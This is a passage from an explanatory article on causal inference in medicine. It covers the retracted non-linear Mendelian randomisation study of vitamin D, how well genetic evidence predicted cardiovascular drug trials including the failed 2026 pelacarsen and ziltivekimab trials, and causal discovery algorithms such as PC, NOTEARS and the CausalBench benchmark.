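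An exposure can also affect disease risk only at certain ages. For example, vitamin D may influence the risk of multiple sclerosis only during childhood. If so, Mendelian randomisation using variants that lower vitamin D levels for life would correctly identify low vitamin D as a cause, but giving adults supplements would not reduce their risk.

### The vitamin D retraction

People with low vitamin D have more heart disease and die earlier, yet large trials of supplements have mostly found no benefit. Most participants in those trials were not deficient, so the trials could have missed a benefit for people who were. In October 2021, *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* published a genetic study that seemed to find such a benefit.

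The study used a non-linear method, which estimates the effect separately at different levels of the exposure. Researchers cannot simply sort people by their vitamin D, because the level is a collider:

variants → vitamin D level ← general health

Among people with equally low levels, those with favourable variants must have had something else lowering their level, such as poor health. The study tried to avoid this problem by subtracting each person's genetic contribution from their level and sorting people by the remainder, known as the residual.

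The subtraction works only if the variants have the same effect on vitamin D in everyone. *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates* (Burgess, 2023), a re-analysis by one of the study's researchers, found that their effect varies. The same genetic difference was associated with 7 nmol/L more vitamin D in the lowest tenth of the population and 34 nmol/L more in the highest tenth.

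Suppose the method subtracts 20 from everyone with favourable variants. Anna lacks them and has a level of 30, so her residual is 30. Ben has them and is healthier. His level would be 40 without the variants, but they add only 5, so his residual is 45 − 20 = 25, lower than Anna's. The lowest group therefore includes many people like Ben, who have both favourable variants and better health, and the variants appear to save lives. In other circumstances the bias can run the other way.

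Burgess compared this method with a newer one, called doubly-ranked. It first puts people with similar genetic scores into sets of ten, then forms the lowest group from the person with the least vitamin D in each set, the next group from the second lowest, and so on. Every group then has nearly the same genetic mix. For the lowest tenth of 333,002 British participants, the odds ratios for death per 10 nmol/L of extra vitamin D were:

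| Method | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Residual, as first published | 0.71 (0.63–0.81) |
| Residual, with vitamin D on a logarithmic scale | 0.86 (0.73–1.01) |
| Doubly-ranked | 0.97 (0.75–1.25) |

On the logarithmic scale, an increase of 40% stands in for the 10 nmol/L, and the effect of the variants is more nearly constant.

The original results also gave clear reason for doubt, because in some analyses vitamin D seemed protective at every level of the vitamin but had no effect or a harmful one in the population as a whole. The researchers later accepted that these estimates could not all reflect causal effects.

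Researchers and readers raised the problem in November 2022, according to the journal's notice, *Retraction and republication* (2024). The journal printed an exchange of letters that December and an expression of concern in July 2023, then retracted the paper in January 2024 and published a corrected version. The corrected paper, *Estimating dose—response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* (Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2023), used data on 386,406 people and found no effect on heart disease, stroke or death at any level of vitamin D. A second paper that used the residual method, in the *European Heart Journal*, has also been retracted, according to *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, a 2026 review. Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024) complain in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*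 that the spurious findings had by then attracted about ten times as many citations as ordinary genetic studies that found no effect.

The newer, doubly-ranked method has problems too. Hamilton and colleagues tested both methods on two negative controls, age and sex. Vitamin D and body mass index cannot change either one, yet they appeared to do so within some groups. For LDL cholesterol, the doubly-ranked method did worse than the older one. In one group, each extra mmol/L seemed to make people 5.7 years older. The method also suggested that lowering LDL prevents the most heart attacks in people whose LDL is already low, while trials suggest the opposite. Hamilton and colleagues called for a pause in publishing such studies.

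Burgess (2024), in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations*, rejected a pause and suggested that the problem might lie in the data. Only about 5% of the people invited to join UK Biobank did so, and who joins may depend on age and sex. The false associations were much weaker in a Norwegian study in which around 70% of those invited took part. Burgess now advises researchers to check age and sex within every group and to adjust for both.

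The corrected vitamin D result therefore rests on a method that is still disputed. It agrees with the trials, but they left the effect in deficient people uncertain, which is what prompted the study. A large benefit for deficient people now looks unlikely, but a modest one remains possible, since the interval for the lowest group runs from 0.75 to 1.25.

### Checks that most studies could run

The researchers could have caught the vitamin D error before publication by running a negative control with the age and sex data they already had. *Challenges and future directions for Mendelian randomization*, a 2026 review in *Nature Genetics* by Sanderson, Levin and colleagues, finds that studies commonly fail to make full use of the data and techniques available for testing their assumptions. The review recommends adding evidence from molecules, cells, animals and natural experiments, because analysing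 more genetic data in the same way would leave the assumptions untested.

Alcohol research, for example, uses variants in two genes, ALDH2 and ADH1B, that alter how the body breaks down alcohol and therefore how much people drink. In East Asia, women drink far less than men, so if the variants affect health only through drinking, they should affect men's health and have little effect on women's. Researchers have found this pattern for blood pressure and oesophageal cancer. A variant that damaged health by some other route would probably do so in both sexes.

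The same research contradicts the old finding that light drinkers have healthier hearts than non-drinkers. The genetic studies show no protection at any level of drinking. Light drinkers may have looked healthier in ordinary studies because the non-drinkers included people who gave up after falling ill. But the genetic variants can also affect health in ways other than changing how much people drink. One ALDH2 variant makes people drink less, yet it also slows the breakdown of acetaldehyde, a carcinogen the body makes from alcohol. Carriers who do drink are therefore exposed to more of it, so a researcher who treated the variant simply as a measure of how much people drink could underestimate the risk of cancer.

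## How well has genetic evidence predicted drug trials?

Drug trials can test predictions from Mendelian randomisation. If inherited differences in LDL cholesterol show that it causes heart attacks, a drug that lowers it should prevent some of them. Several such predictions have come true, but two large trials in 2026 contradicted what most heart specialists expected from the genetic evidence.

### PCSK9, the best success

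PCSK9 is a protein that makes the liver clear less LDL cholesterol from the blood. Some people inherit variants that weaken it. Cohen, Boerwinkle and colleagues reported in 2006 that white Americans with one such variant had 15% less LDL cholesterol than those without it and about half the rate of coronary heart disease. Companies then developed antibodies that block the protein.

The FOURIER trial (2017) gave one of these antibodies, evolocumab, or a placebo to 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease who were already taking statins. Evolocumab lowered LDL cholesterol by 59%, and the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.92) after a median of 2.2 years. VESALIUS-CV, whose results came out in November 2025, tested the drug in 12,257 people with atherosclerosis (fatty deposits in the arteries) or diabetes who had never had a heart attack or stroke.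 After a median of 4.6 years, the hazard ratio for coronary death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke was 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86).

The genetic evidence correctly predicted the direction of the drug's effect but poorly predicted its size. A lifelong 15% reduction in LDL cholesterol roughly halved the rate of disease, whereas a few years on a drug that lowered LDL four times as much prevented 15% to 25% of events.

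### Two good predictors that made poor targets

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so including it improves any model that forecasts them. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) examined a genetic variant that raises HDL cholesterol but not other blood fats. The ordinary correlation implied that carriers would have 13% fewer heart attacks, but their odds ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), which is almost no difference from non-carriers.

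Four large trials tested drugs that raise HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP:

| Drug | Year of report | Rise in HDL cholesterol | Hazard or rate ratio for events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 2007 | 72% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 2012 | 31–40% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 2017 | 133% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 2017 | 104% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

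Anacetrapib also lowered the harmful kinds of cholesterol, enough to explain its modest benefit. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, a side effect of the molecule that no study of HDL variants could have revealed. The genetic result came too late to predict torcetrapib's failure, but it came before the last two reports in the table.

C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, also predicts heart disease well. In 2011, however, an international collaboration with data on 194,418 people found no association between genetically higher CRP and coronary disease (odds ratio 1.00 per standard deviation, 0.90 to 1.13). This suggests that lowering CRP alone would not prevent coronary disease, but that prediction is less well tested because no large trial has used a drug that lowers only CRP.

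### What "2.6 times as likely" counts

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) paired each drug's target with the disease the drug was meant to treat, then followed the pairs from the first human trials to approval. A pair had genetic support if a database linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. By their much-quoted estimate, pairs with support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as pairs without it.

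If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, for example, 26% of those with it would succeed and 74% would still fail. Genetic support can therefore be valuable to a company with many programmes even if it does little to predict the outcome of any single trial.

The estimate covers any recorded link between a gene and a disease, even if nobody has used the gene to estimate the effect of an exposure, and it doesn't measure whether a drug achieved the predicted benefit. It is therefore not a test of Mendelian randomisation. Some of the links are to rare disorders caused by a single gene, for which the ratio was higher still. The comparison is also observational, because companies choose which programmes to run. Programmes with genetic support may differ in other ways that affect approval, such as how common the disease is.

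### Two failures in 2026

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle like LDL with an extra protein attached. Shi, Shringarpure and colleagues estimate its heritability at 75% to 90% in *Evaluating genetically-predicted causal effects of lipoprotein(a) in human diseases*. Most of that heritability is due to a single gene, LPA, so variants of the gene are unusually strong instruments. Novartis's drug pelacarsen blocks the genetic message that liver cells need to make the extra protein.

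People with genetic variants that weaken the receptor for interleukin-6, an inflammatory protein, have slightly less coronary disease. Ziltivekimab, an antibody from Novo Nordisk, binds to interleukin-6 itself. *Human Genetics Informing Drug Development in Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2025 review by deGoma, used interleukin-6 as its case study.

Both companies' trials compared the drug with a placebo and reported in full on 7 November 2026. The figures come from *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) and *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026).

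| | Lp(a)HORIZON | ZEUS |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Pelacarsen | Ziltivekimab |
| Patients | 8,322 with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a) | 6,376 with cardiovascular disease, kidney disease and raised CRP |
| Median follow-up | 4.7 years | 33 months |
| Effect on the target | Lp(a) down 78% | Free interleukin-6 down 76 percentage points more than on placebo |
| Main events, drug | 511 (12.3%) | 561 (17.6%) |
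| Main events, placebo | 503 (12.1%) | 565 (17.7%) |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 1.02 (0.90–1.15) | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82–1.17) | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) |

The main events were cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Lp(a)HORIZON also counted urgent operations to reopen arteries. Ziltivekimab also did some harm. Serious infections affected 20.4% of patients on the drug and 17.9% of those on placebo, and 3.2% and 2.5%, respectively, died of infection.

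The pelacarsen result was the bigger surprise. Schwitzer (2026) collected doctors' reactions, including "I am flabbergasted," in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*. Shortly before the result, Stein had called the Mendelian randomisation evidence compelling in *When the First Trial Fools Us*, but warned that nobody yet knew whether lowering Lp(a) would prevent heart disease.

Lp(a) can be useful for forecasting despite the failure. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the researchers still advise everyone to have their level measured to help estimate their risk.

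### What the genetic evidence implied for pelacarsen

A rough calculation shows how far the trial fell short. After 12 months, the median Lp(a) level was 64 nmol/L with pelacarsen and 233 nmol/L with placebo, a difference of 169. The genetic studies used mg/dL, which measures the particles' weight, whereas nmol/L counts them. No exact conversion exists because the particles vary in size from person to person. Common conversion factors run from about 2.0 to 2.5 nmol/L per mg/dL, so the difference was somewhere between

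169 / 2.5 = 68 mg/dL and 169 / 2.0 = 85 mg/dL

Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018), in *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease*, estimated that each 10 mg/dL of genetically lower Lp(a) reduces the odds of coronary disease by about 6%. A difference of 68 mg/dL gives an odds ratio of about 0.67. These estimates are for lifelong differences, and the PCSK9 trials showed that a few years of treatment achieve much less.

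The researchers therefore used LDL cholesterol, which has been through many trials, as a yardstick. They calculated that lowering Lp(a) by 101.5 mg/dL should prevent as much coronary disease as lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L. Lamina and Kronenberg (2019), using other genetic data, put the figure at 65.7 mg/dL. In pooled statin trials, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol lowered the rate of major vascular events by about 22%, so

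predicted hazard ratio = 0.78 ^ (fall in Lp(a) / equivalent of 1 mmol/L of LDL)

| Equivalent of 1 mmol/L of LDL | Fall in Lp(a) | Predicted hazard ratio | If 35% of patients had no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101.5 mg/dL | 68 mg/dL | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 101.5 mg/dL | 85 mg/dL | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 65.7 mg/dL | 68 mg/dL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 65.7 mg/dL | 85 mg/dL | 0.73 | 0.82 |

All four predictions in the third column are below 0.90, the lower end of the trial's interval. The unit conversion matters less than the choice of equivalence, and neither is enough to explain the result.

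The last column allows for patients who stopped treatment, which 35.1% of those on pelacarsen did before the end, compared with 18.3% of those on placebo. It treats them all as if they had never taken the drug:

0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.90

This exaggerates the problem because many of those who stopped must have taken the drug for months or years. Even so, only the weakest prediction reaches the edge of the trial's interval. The confidence interval for the equivalence of 101.5 mg/dL extends to 137, and using that value would raise the weakest prediction from 0.85 to 0.88 before any allowance for stopping. The genetic forecast and the trial can be reconciled this way, but only if several doubtful assumptions are all wrong in the same direction.

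### Why lowering lipoprotein(a) may not have helped

The investigators suggest that patients' other risk factors were so well controlled that the drug could add little. More than three-quarters of the patients were on high-intensity statins, and their median LDL cholesterol was only 65 mg/dL. Good background treatment reduces the number of events but doesn't usually eliminate a drug's relative effect. Evolocumab worked in patients already on statins, and Lp(a)HORIZON recorded over 1,000 events, enough to detect a reduction of the predicted size. The explanation therefore holds only if Lp(a) does harm mainly when LDL cholesterol is high. The trial found no sign of benefit in any prespecified subgroup.

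Pelacarsen might also have caused some harm that cancelled out any benefit, as torcetrapib may have done through its effect on blood pressure. Influenza-like reactions affected 32% of patients on pelacarsen and 6% on placebo, and 19 patients had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. But serious adverse events were less common with pelacarsen (37.3%) than with placebo (41.1%), so any hidden harm would have to be fairly specific to the heart and arteries.

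A more plausible explanation is that treatment came too late. The patients were 60 years old on average, and 77% had already had a heart attack. If Lp(a) damages arteries slowly over decades, removing it at 60 may leave most of the damage in place. Even at the most favourable end of the trial's interval, 0.90, the effect is only about a quarter of the lifelong effect on the logarithmic scale. But LDL cholesterol also causes harm over decades, and lowering it helps within two or three years. For this explanation to hold, Lp(a) would have to act more slowly than LDL or do damage that is harder to reverse.

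Every patient in the trial also already had cardiovascular disease, whereas the genetic evidence was mostly about who develops it. Lp(a) could help start the disease but contribute little to later events. For LDL cholesterol this distinction mattered little, since evolocumab worked both before and after a first heart attack or stroke.

Finally, the causal claim could be wrong. Lp(a) instruments all come from one small region of the genome, so they could share a flaw. For instance, the gene next to LPA makes plasminogen, which helps dissolve blood clots. A variant that affected both genes could raise Lp(a) but cause heart attacks through clotting. Variants that change the number of Lp(a) particles often change their size too, but this explains the failure less convincingly, because a drug that removes most of the particles should remove most of the harm, whatever their size.

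With the evidence so far, it is hard to tell whether a trial failed because treatment started too late or because the causal claim was false. Researchers can defend almost any genetic prediction after a failed trial by saying that treatment should have started earlier. That explanation is credible only if it also predicts something new, such as a benefit in people treated before their first heart attack.

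### Why ZEUS is a weaker contradiction

The genetic prediction for ziltivekimab was vaguer. In 2012, a study of about 200,000 people found that each copy of a common variant in the receptor gene, IL6R, lowered CRP by 7.5% and the risk of coronary disease by 3.4%. ZEUS could not have detected an effect that small, since its interval extends about 12% either side of its estimate. The case for the drug depended on the assumption that it would produce a much larger benefit by blocking interleukin-6 much more strongly than the variant does.

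The variant also affects the interleukin-6 receptor, while ziltivekimab removes interleukin-6, the molecule that binds to it. According to Campbell's report on ZEUS, the investigators noted that the genetic evidence is most consistent for the receptor. Blocking the receptor could have different effects from removing interleukin-6, because the receptor exists both on the surface of cells and free in the blood.

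A year before the full ZEUS results were published, Zhang, Omarov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *IL6 genetic perturbation mimicking IL-6 inhibition is associated with lower cardiometabolic risk*, using 12 variants in or near the gene for interleukin-6 itself. For variants that together lowered CRP by 24%, the odds ratio for coronary disease was 0.92 (0.88 to 0.95). The variants' effects on a range of blood markers closely matched those of ziltivekimab in an earlier trial. The variants were also associated with less rheumatoid arthritis, which drugs that block interleukin-6 signalling are known to treat.

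This makes the difference between receptor and ligand a less likely explanation for the failure, but the study has weaknesses. The 12 variants explain only 0.17% of the variation in CRP. The colocalisation analysis found no significant evidence that the same variant affects both CRP and coronary disease, which the researchers attribute to weak associations. The variants were also associated with fewer hospital admissions for pneumonia, whereas ziltivekimab increased serious infections. The receptor variants, which are linked to more bacterial infections, predicted that effect better. One of the researchers worked for Tourmaline Bio, a company developing another antibody against interleukin-6.

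Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not extrapolate beyond 24%. Doing so shows how uncertain the forecast was. Ziltivekimab lowered CRP by roughly 64%, which is like applying a 24% reduction 3.7 times over:

0.92 ^ 3.7 = 0.73

That is a lifelong effect, so the forecast for a trial depends on how much of it a few years of treatment can achieve. Hamilton and colleagues' comparison for LDL cholesterol suggests about 70%, which would give a hazard ratio of about 0.8, but ZEUS rules that out. The LDL comparison in the pelacarsen calculation implies about 40%, which would give 0.88. That is at the edge of the ZEUS interval, so a small benefit remains possible.

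The two targets are also connected. *Mendelian Randomization Reveals Interleukin-6 Receptor-Lipoprotein(a) Interplay With Independent Cardiovascular Risk Reductions* (Kheirkhah, Di Maio and colleagues, 2026) found that interleukin-6 receptor signalling affects Lp(a) levels. Some of the protection from the receptor variants might therefore come from lower Lp(a), although the researchers describe the two risk reductions as independent.

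### The wrong patients, or the wrong marker?

ZEUS does not refute the idea that inflammation causes heart attacks. *The Coronary Artery Inflammation Controversy* (Topol, 2026) cites five randomised trials of colchicine, an old anti-inflammatory drug, which together found 25% fewer heart attacks and 46% fewer strokes. In the CANTOS trial, an antibody against interleukin-1β, a protein that acts earlier in the same pathway, reduced cardiovascular events by about 15% at its two higher doses.

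Topol argues that both failed trials relied on blood levels that may not reflect risk as accurately as doctors thought. CRP and interleukin-6 rise with any inflammation, including from arthritis or a cold. ZEUS enrolled people with kidney disease and raised CRP, so in some of them the inflammation may have been outside the arteries. The argument fits Lp(a) less well, because Lp(a) levels are mostly inherited and the genetic studies did not depend on them alone.

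The ZEUS patients were also about ten years older than those in CANTOS, and more of them had diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. Paul Ridker, who led ZEUS, thinks the trial may have tested an effective drug in the wrong population. He also raises the possibility that drugs should act earlier in the pathway, as the CANTOS antibody did.

In September 2026, Topol discussed the failures with Marios Georgakis, one of the researchers who studied the interleukin-6 variants. In the introduction to *Marios Georgakis*, Topol and Georgakis (2026) say the two trials may have failed for different reasons. They reject the view that heart-drug research has used up its easy discoveries, which a *Wall Street Journal* article had compared to oil wells.

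### The argument about AI

In the passage that Schwitzer quotes, the news site STAT draws on the two trials to advise readers to remember heart drugs the next time somebody promises that AI will cure every disease. It argues that genetics "was supposed to increase the odds of success – and did anything but."

This goes too far as a verdict on genetics. Two failures are consistent with a method that raises the chance of success from 10% to 26%, and the same method succeeded with PCSK9. The warning about AI is better founded. Computer searches for drug targets often use this kind of genetic evidence, so a search could have ranked both targets highly and been wrong for the same reasons as the experts. A faster search would not have produced the answer much sooner either. Lp(a)HORIZON enrolled its first patient in December 2019 and reported almost seven years later, mostly because researchers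 had to wait for enough heart attacks and strokes to happen.

### Trials that could separate the explanations

Three more drugs that lower Lp(a) are in large outcome trials, and ziltivekimab is still in one.

| Drug | How the trial differs from the one that failed | What a benefit would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Olpasiran | Lowers Lp(a) by more than 90% | Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) too little, or had a harmful side effect |
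| Lepodisiran | Includes people who have not yet had a cardiovascular event | If only they benefit, treatment has to start early |
| Muvalaplin | A tablet that works differently from the injected drugs | The injected drugs may have a shared problem |
| Ziltivekimab (ARTEMIS) | Treats patients soon after a heart attack | ZEUS chose the wrong patients |

Olpasiran's trial requires patients to have an Lp(a) level of at least 200 nmol/L, so a 90% reduction would lower it by at least 180 nmol/L, compared with 169 nmol/L for pelacarsen. For many patients, the difference in how much the two drugs lower Lp(a) may be modest. If olpasiran also fails, side effects and early stopping will be unlikely explanations for the pelacarsen result.

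Results from ARTEMIS are expected in the first half of 2027, according to HCPLive's *Ziltivekimab Fails to Reduce MACE Risk in Phase 3 ZEUS Trial* (2026). Novo Nordisk stopped two other trials of ziltivekimab, HERMES and ATHENA, in September 2026 because the drug was not working for heart failure, according to Redacción Médica's *Novo Nordisk suspende dos ensayos de su medicamento para enfermedades cardiovasculares* (2026). ARTEMIS also uses ziltivekimab, so it can't settle whether the receptor would have been a better target. That would take a large trial of a receptor blocker such as tocilizumab, which doctors already prescribe for arthritis.

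If all the Lp(a) trials fail, including among people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, the causal claim will look much weaker. But the trials could also fail because Lp(a) does its damage before middle age. To rule that out, researchers would have to lower Lp(a) in young adults and follow them for decades.

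## Can an algorithm discover causes from data?

A causal discovery algorithm takes a table of measurements and infers a causal graph, or part of one, from the pattern of correlations. Target-trial emulation and Mendelian randomisation test a cause that somebody has already proposed, such as lipoprotein(a), but causal discovery can start without one. This appeals to drug companies, which have to choose targets from about 20,000 human genes and can't draw the graph by hand.

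### Three graphs that fit the same data

The correlation between two variables is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one affects the other. A third variable can help. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they are unrelated among people who have the same value of the third. Suppose researchers record whether a gene is active in each of 1,000 people, whether a tissue is inflamed and whether the person has a disease:

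| People | Gene active | Ill | Gene inactive | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Not inflamed | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

People with the active gene are more often ill, but the difference disappears among people with the same state of inflammation. Three graphs can produce exactly these numbers:

gene → inflammation → disease

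gene ← inflammation → disease

gene ← inflammation ← disease

The first graph is a chain, the second is a fork, and the third is a chain in the opposite direction. Data from a million more people would not show which graph is right. But a drug that switched the gene off in everyone would cut the disease rate from 30% to 18% if the first graph is right, and would not change it if either of the others is.

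A collider leaves a different pattern:

gene → inflammation ← disease

In this graph, the gene and the disease are uncorrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same state of inflammation, as the ear and throat infections were in the clinic. Chains and forks don't produce this pattern, so an algorithm can recognise a collider from data.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. Data alone usually identify the class but not the graph within it. Some methods can distinguish between graphs in the same class when effects are non-linear or random variation does not follow a bell curve, because the two possible causal directions then produce different patterns in the data.

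### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns this reasoning into a procedure. Add a fourth variable to the example, an anti-inflammatory treatment that some people take for back pain, regardless of the gene. Suppose the true graph is

gene → inflammation ← treatment

inflammation → disease

The algorithm receives only the measurements and proceeds as follows:

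1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. The gene and the treatment are, so their link goes.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Given inflammation, the disease is independent of both the gene and the treatment. Three links remain, all of them to inflammation.
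4. Look for colliders. The gene and the treatment both link to inflammation but not to each other, and they were independent without any adjustment for inflammation. Only a collider fits, so both arrows point to inflammation.
5. Orient any other link that has only one possible direction. An arrow from disease to inflammation would create a second collider, with the gene as the other cause. Step 3 rules that out, so the arrow runs from inflammation to disease.

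PC recovers the whole graph here because the treatment creates a collider. If doctors had instead prescribed the drug in response to inflammation, the gene and the treatment would be correlated and there would be no collider. PC would then return three links without arrowheads, which would be consistent with four graphs.

Each removal also depends on a statistical test. In a small study, the test can miss a weak correlation, causing PC to delete a real link, and that error affects the later steps.

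### What the algorithm takes for granted

PC relies on two assumptions that connect graphs to data. The Markov condition is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. Faithfulness is the converse, that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails if a gene promotes a disease through inflammation and prevents it equally by another route. The two effects cancel out, so the gene and the disease look unrelated and PC removes any link between them.

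Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that researchers cannot test faithfulness. Effects would rarely cancel exactly if their strengths were unrelated. But the body keeps many quantities steady, so near-cancellation may be less rare, and a small study can't tell the resulting tiny correlation from none.

PC also assumes that there are no feedback loops and that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. A related algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), drops the second of these requirements. It uses similar tests but draws weaker conclusions, with a circle wherever the data leave the end of an arrow undecided:

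| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other; they have a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The data leave all these possibilities open |

In the four-variable example, FCI can no longer determine whether the gene or the treatment causes inflammation, so it returns "o→" for both. But it keeps the arrow from inflammation to disease. If inflammation and disease had a hidden common cause, inflammation would be a collider between the gene and that cause, and adjusting for inflammation would make the gene and the disease correlated, but they are uncorrelated after that adjustment. The gene plays much the same role here as an instrument in Mendelian randomisation.

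### Scoring whole graphs

Another family of methods gives each graph a score and looks for the best one. Ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, so nobody can score them all. GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) starts with no links and adds whichever link improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes links in the same way. A common score is

log-likelihood − ½ × number of parameters × log(number of patients)

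The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. Equivalent graphs get the same score, so GES searches through equivalence classes rather than individual graphs. It requires much the same assumptions as PC.

NOTEARS, published in 2018, replaces the stepwise search with a continuous optimisation like the one that trains a neural network. It puts the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix W and minimises

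‖X − XW‖² / 2n + λ × Σ |W|

subject to trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here X holds the values of d variables for n patients. The first term is the error in predicting each variable from its supposed causes, and λ sets the penalty for adding arrows. W∘W is W with every entry squared. The left side of the constraint adds up the strengths of all closed loops, so it equals zero only if the graph has none.

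### A shortcut in the simulations

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data, because then they know the true graph. NOTEARS did very well on such data, and even found the direction of arrows that independence tests could not settle. Reisach and colleagues found that this was largely because variance in the simulated data tended to increase from cause to effect, which NOTEARS could use to orient the arrows.

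Suppose A causes B, A has a variance of 1, and B equals A plus random noise with a variance of 1. B then has a variance of 2. The squared error of a graph is the variance of its first variable plus whatever variance remains in the second after prediction from the first:

| Data | Error if A → B | Error if B → A | Graph chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
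| A recorded in units half the size | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B → A |
| Both rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |

The method picks the right arrow only because the effect varies more than its cause, and changing the units reverses the arrow. In the usual simulations, noise accumulates from cause to effect. On average, more than 94% of the directed paths in the simulated graphs led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one.

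To show how much the variances alone reveal, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method called sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS on the original data. After the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and found neither the true graph nor an equivalent one. It had been using the variances as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia network used the hospital's metal tokens.

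Some of these clues remain after rescaling. In a simulated chain, the correlations between neighbouring variables tend to grow stronger from cause to effect, and a rule based on this pattern identifies the direction better than chance.

The problem may also affect recent work. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 25 genes and measured how well each method ranked true links above false ones, where 1 is perfect. On clean data NOTEARS scored 0.99, GES 0.94, PC 0.92 and plain correlation 0.81. But every gene had the same amount of noise, so the direction of links can be inferred from the genes' variances, and their simplified version of GES sorted the genes by variance.

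The drop in scores on messier data is more informative, since it happened despite this advantage. Single-cell measurements often miss genes that are only slightly active. When the simulation deleted 80% of the readings, all three causal methods and plain correlation scored between 0.51 and 0.53. With 16 hidden common causes, every method scored between 0.59 and 0.70.

### Proteins in immune cells

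The classic test on real biology uses data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. *Reconstruction of Cellular Signal Transduction Networks Using Perturbation Assays and Linear Programming* describes the data as measurements of 11 signalling molecules in single human immune cells, from nine experiments that stimulated or inhibited parts of the network. Sachs's algorithm recovered most of the links biologists already knew. It also predicted that the protein Erk affects the protein Akt, a link that was not well established. When the team silenced the gene for one form of Erk, Akt became less active, as predicted.

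This is a success, but the network was small, biologists already knew most of it, and the data came from interventions. Researchers have since tested many algorithms on the same 11 molecules. Reisach and colleagues found that variance predicted causal order only slightly better than chance in these data (57% versus 50%), and that none of the algorithms they compared was consistently best.

### Thousands of knocked-down genes

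Biologists can now reduce the activity of hundreds of chosen genes, one per cell, and measure how the other genes in each cell respond. CausalBench, a benchmark from a team at the drug company GSK, uses two such datasets. One covers 622 targeted genes in leukaemia cells, the other covers 383 in cells from the lining of the retina, and each dataset includes over 160,000 cells.

Nobody knows the true graph, so the team reserved a fifth of the cells to check the predictions. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, knocking down A should change B. The team measured the average size of that change over all the predicted arrows. They also calculated the false omission rate, which is the share of gene pairs the method left unconnected in which the knock-down had a detectable effect. Finally, they compared the arrows with databases of known interactions, using an F1 score, which is 1 for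 perfect agreement.

In theory, methods that use the knock-downs should do better, because interventions rule out some of the equivalent graphs. In the first version of the benchmark, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, found that they did not. The team then held a contest, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, give these results for the leukaemia cells:

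| Method | Uses knock-downs | Average change | False omission rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference (contest) | Yes | 0.442 | 13.4% | 0.168 |
| Guanlab (contest) | Yes | 0.386 | 14.2% | 0.223 |
| sortnregress | No | 0.161 | 17.1% | 0.084 |
| NOTEARS (linear) | No | 0.163 | 18.5% | 0.000 |
| GES | No | 0.160 | 18.5% | 0.013 |
| GIES (GES with interventions) | Yes | 0.155 | 18.2% | 0.023 |
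| PC | No | 0.154 | 18.4% | 0.022 |

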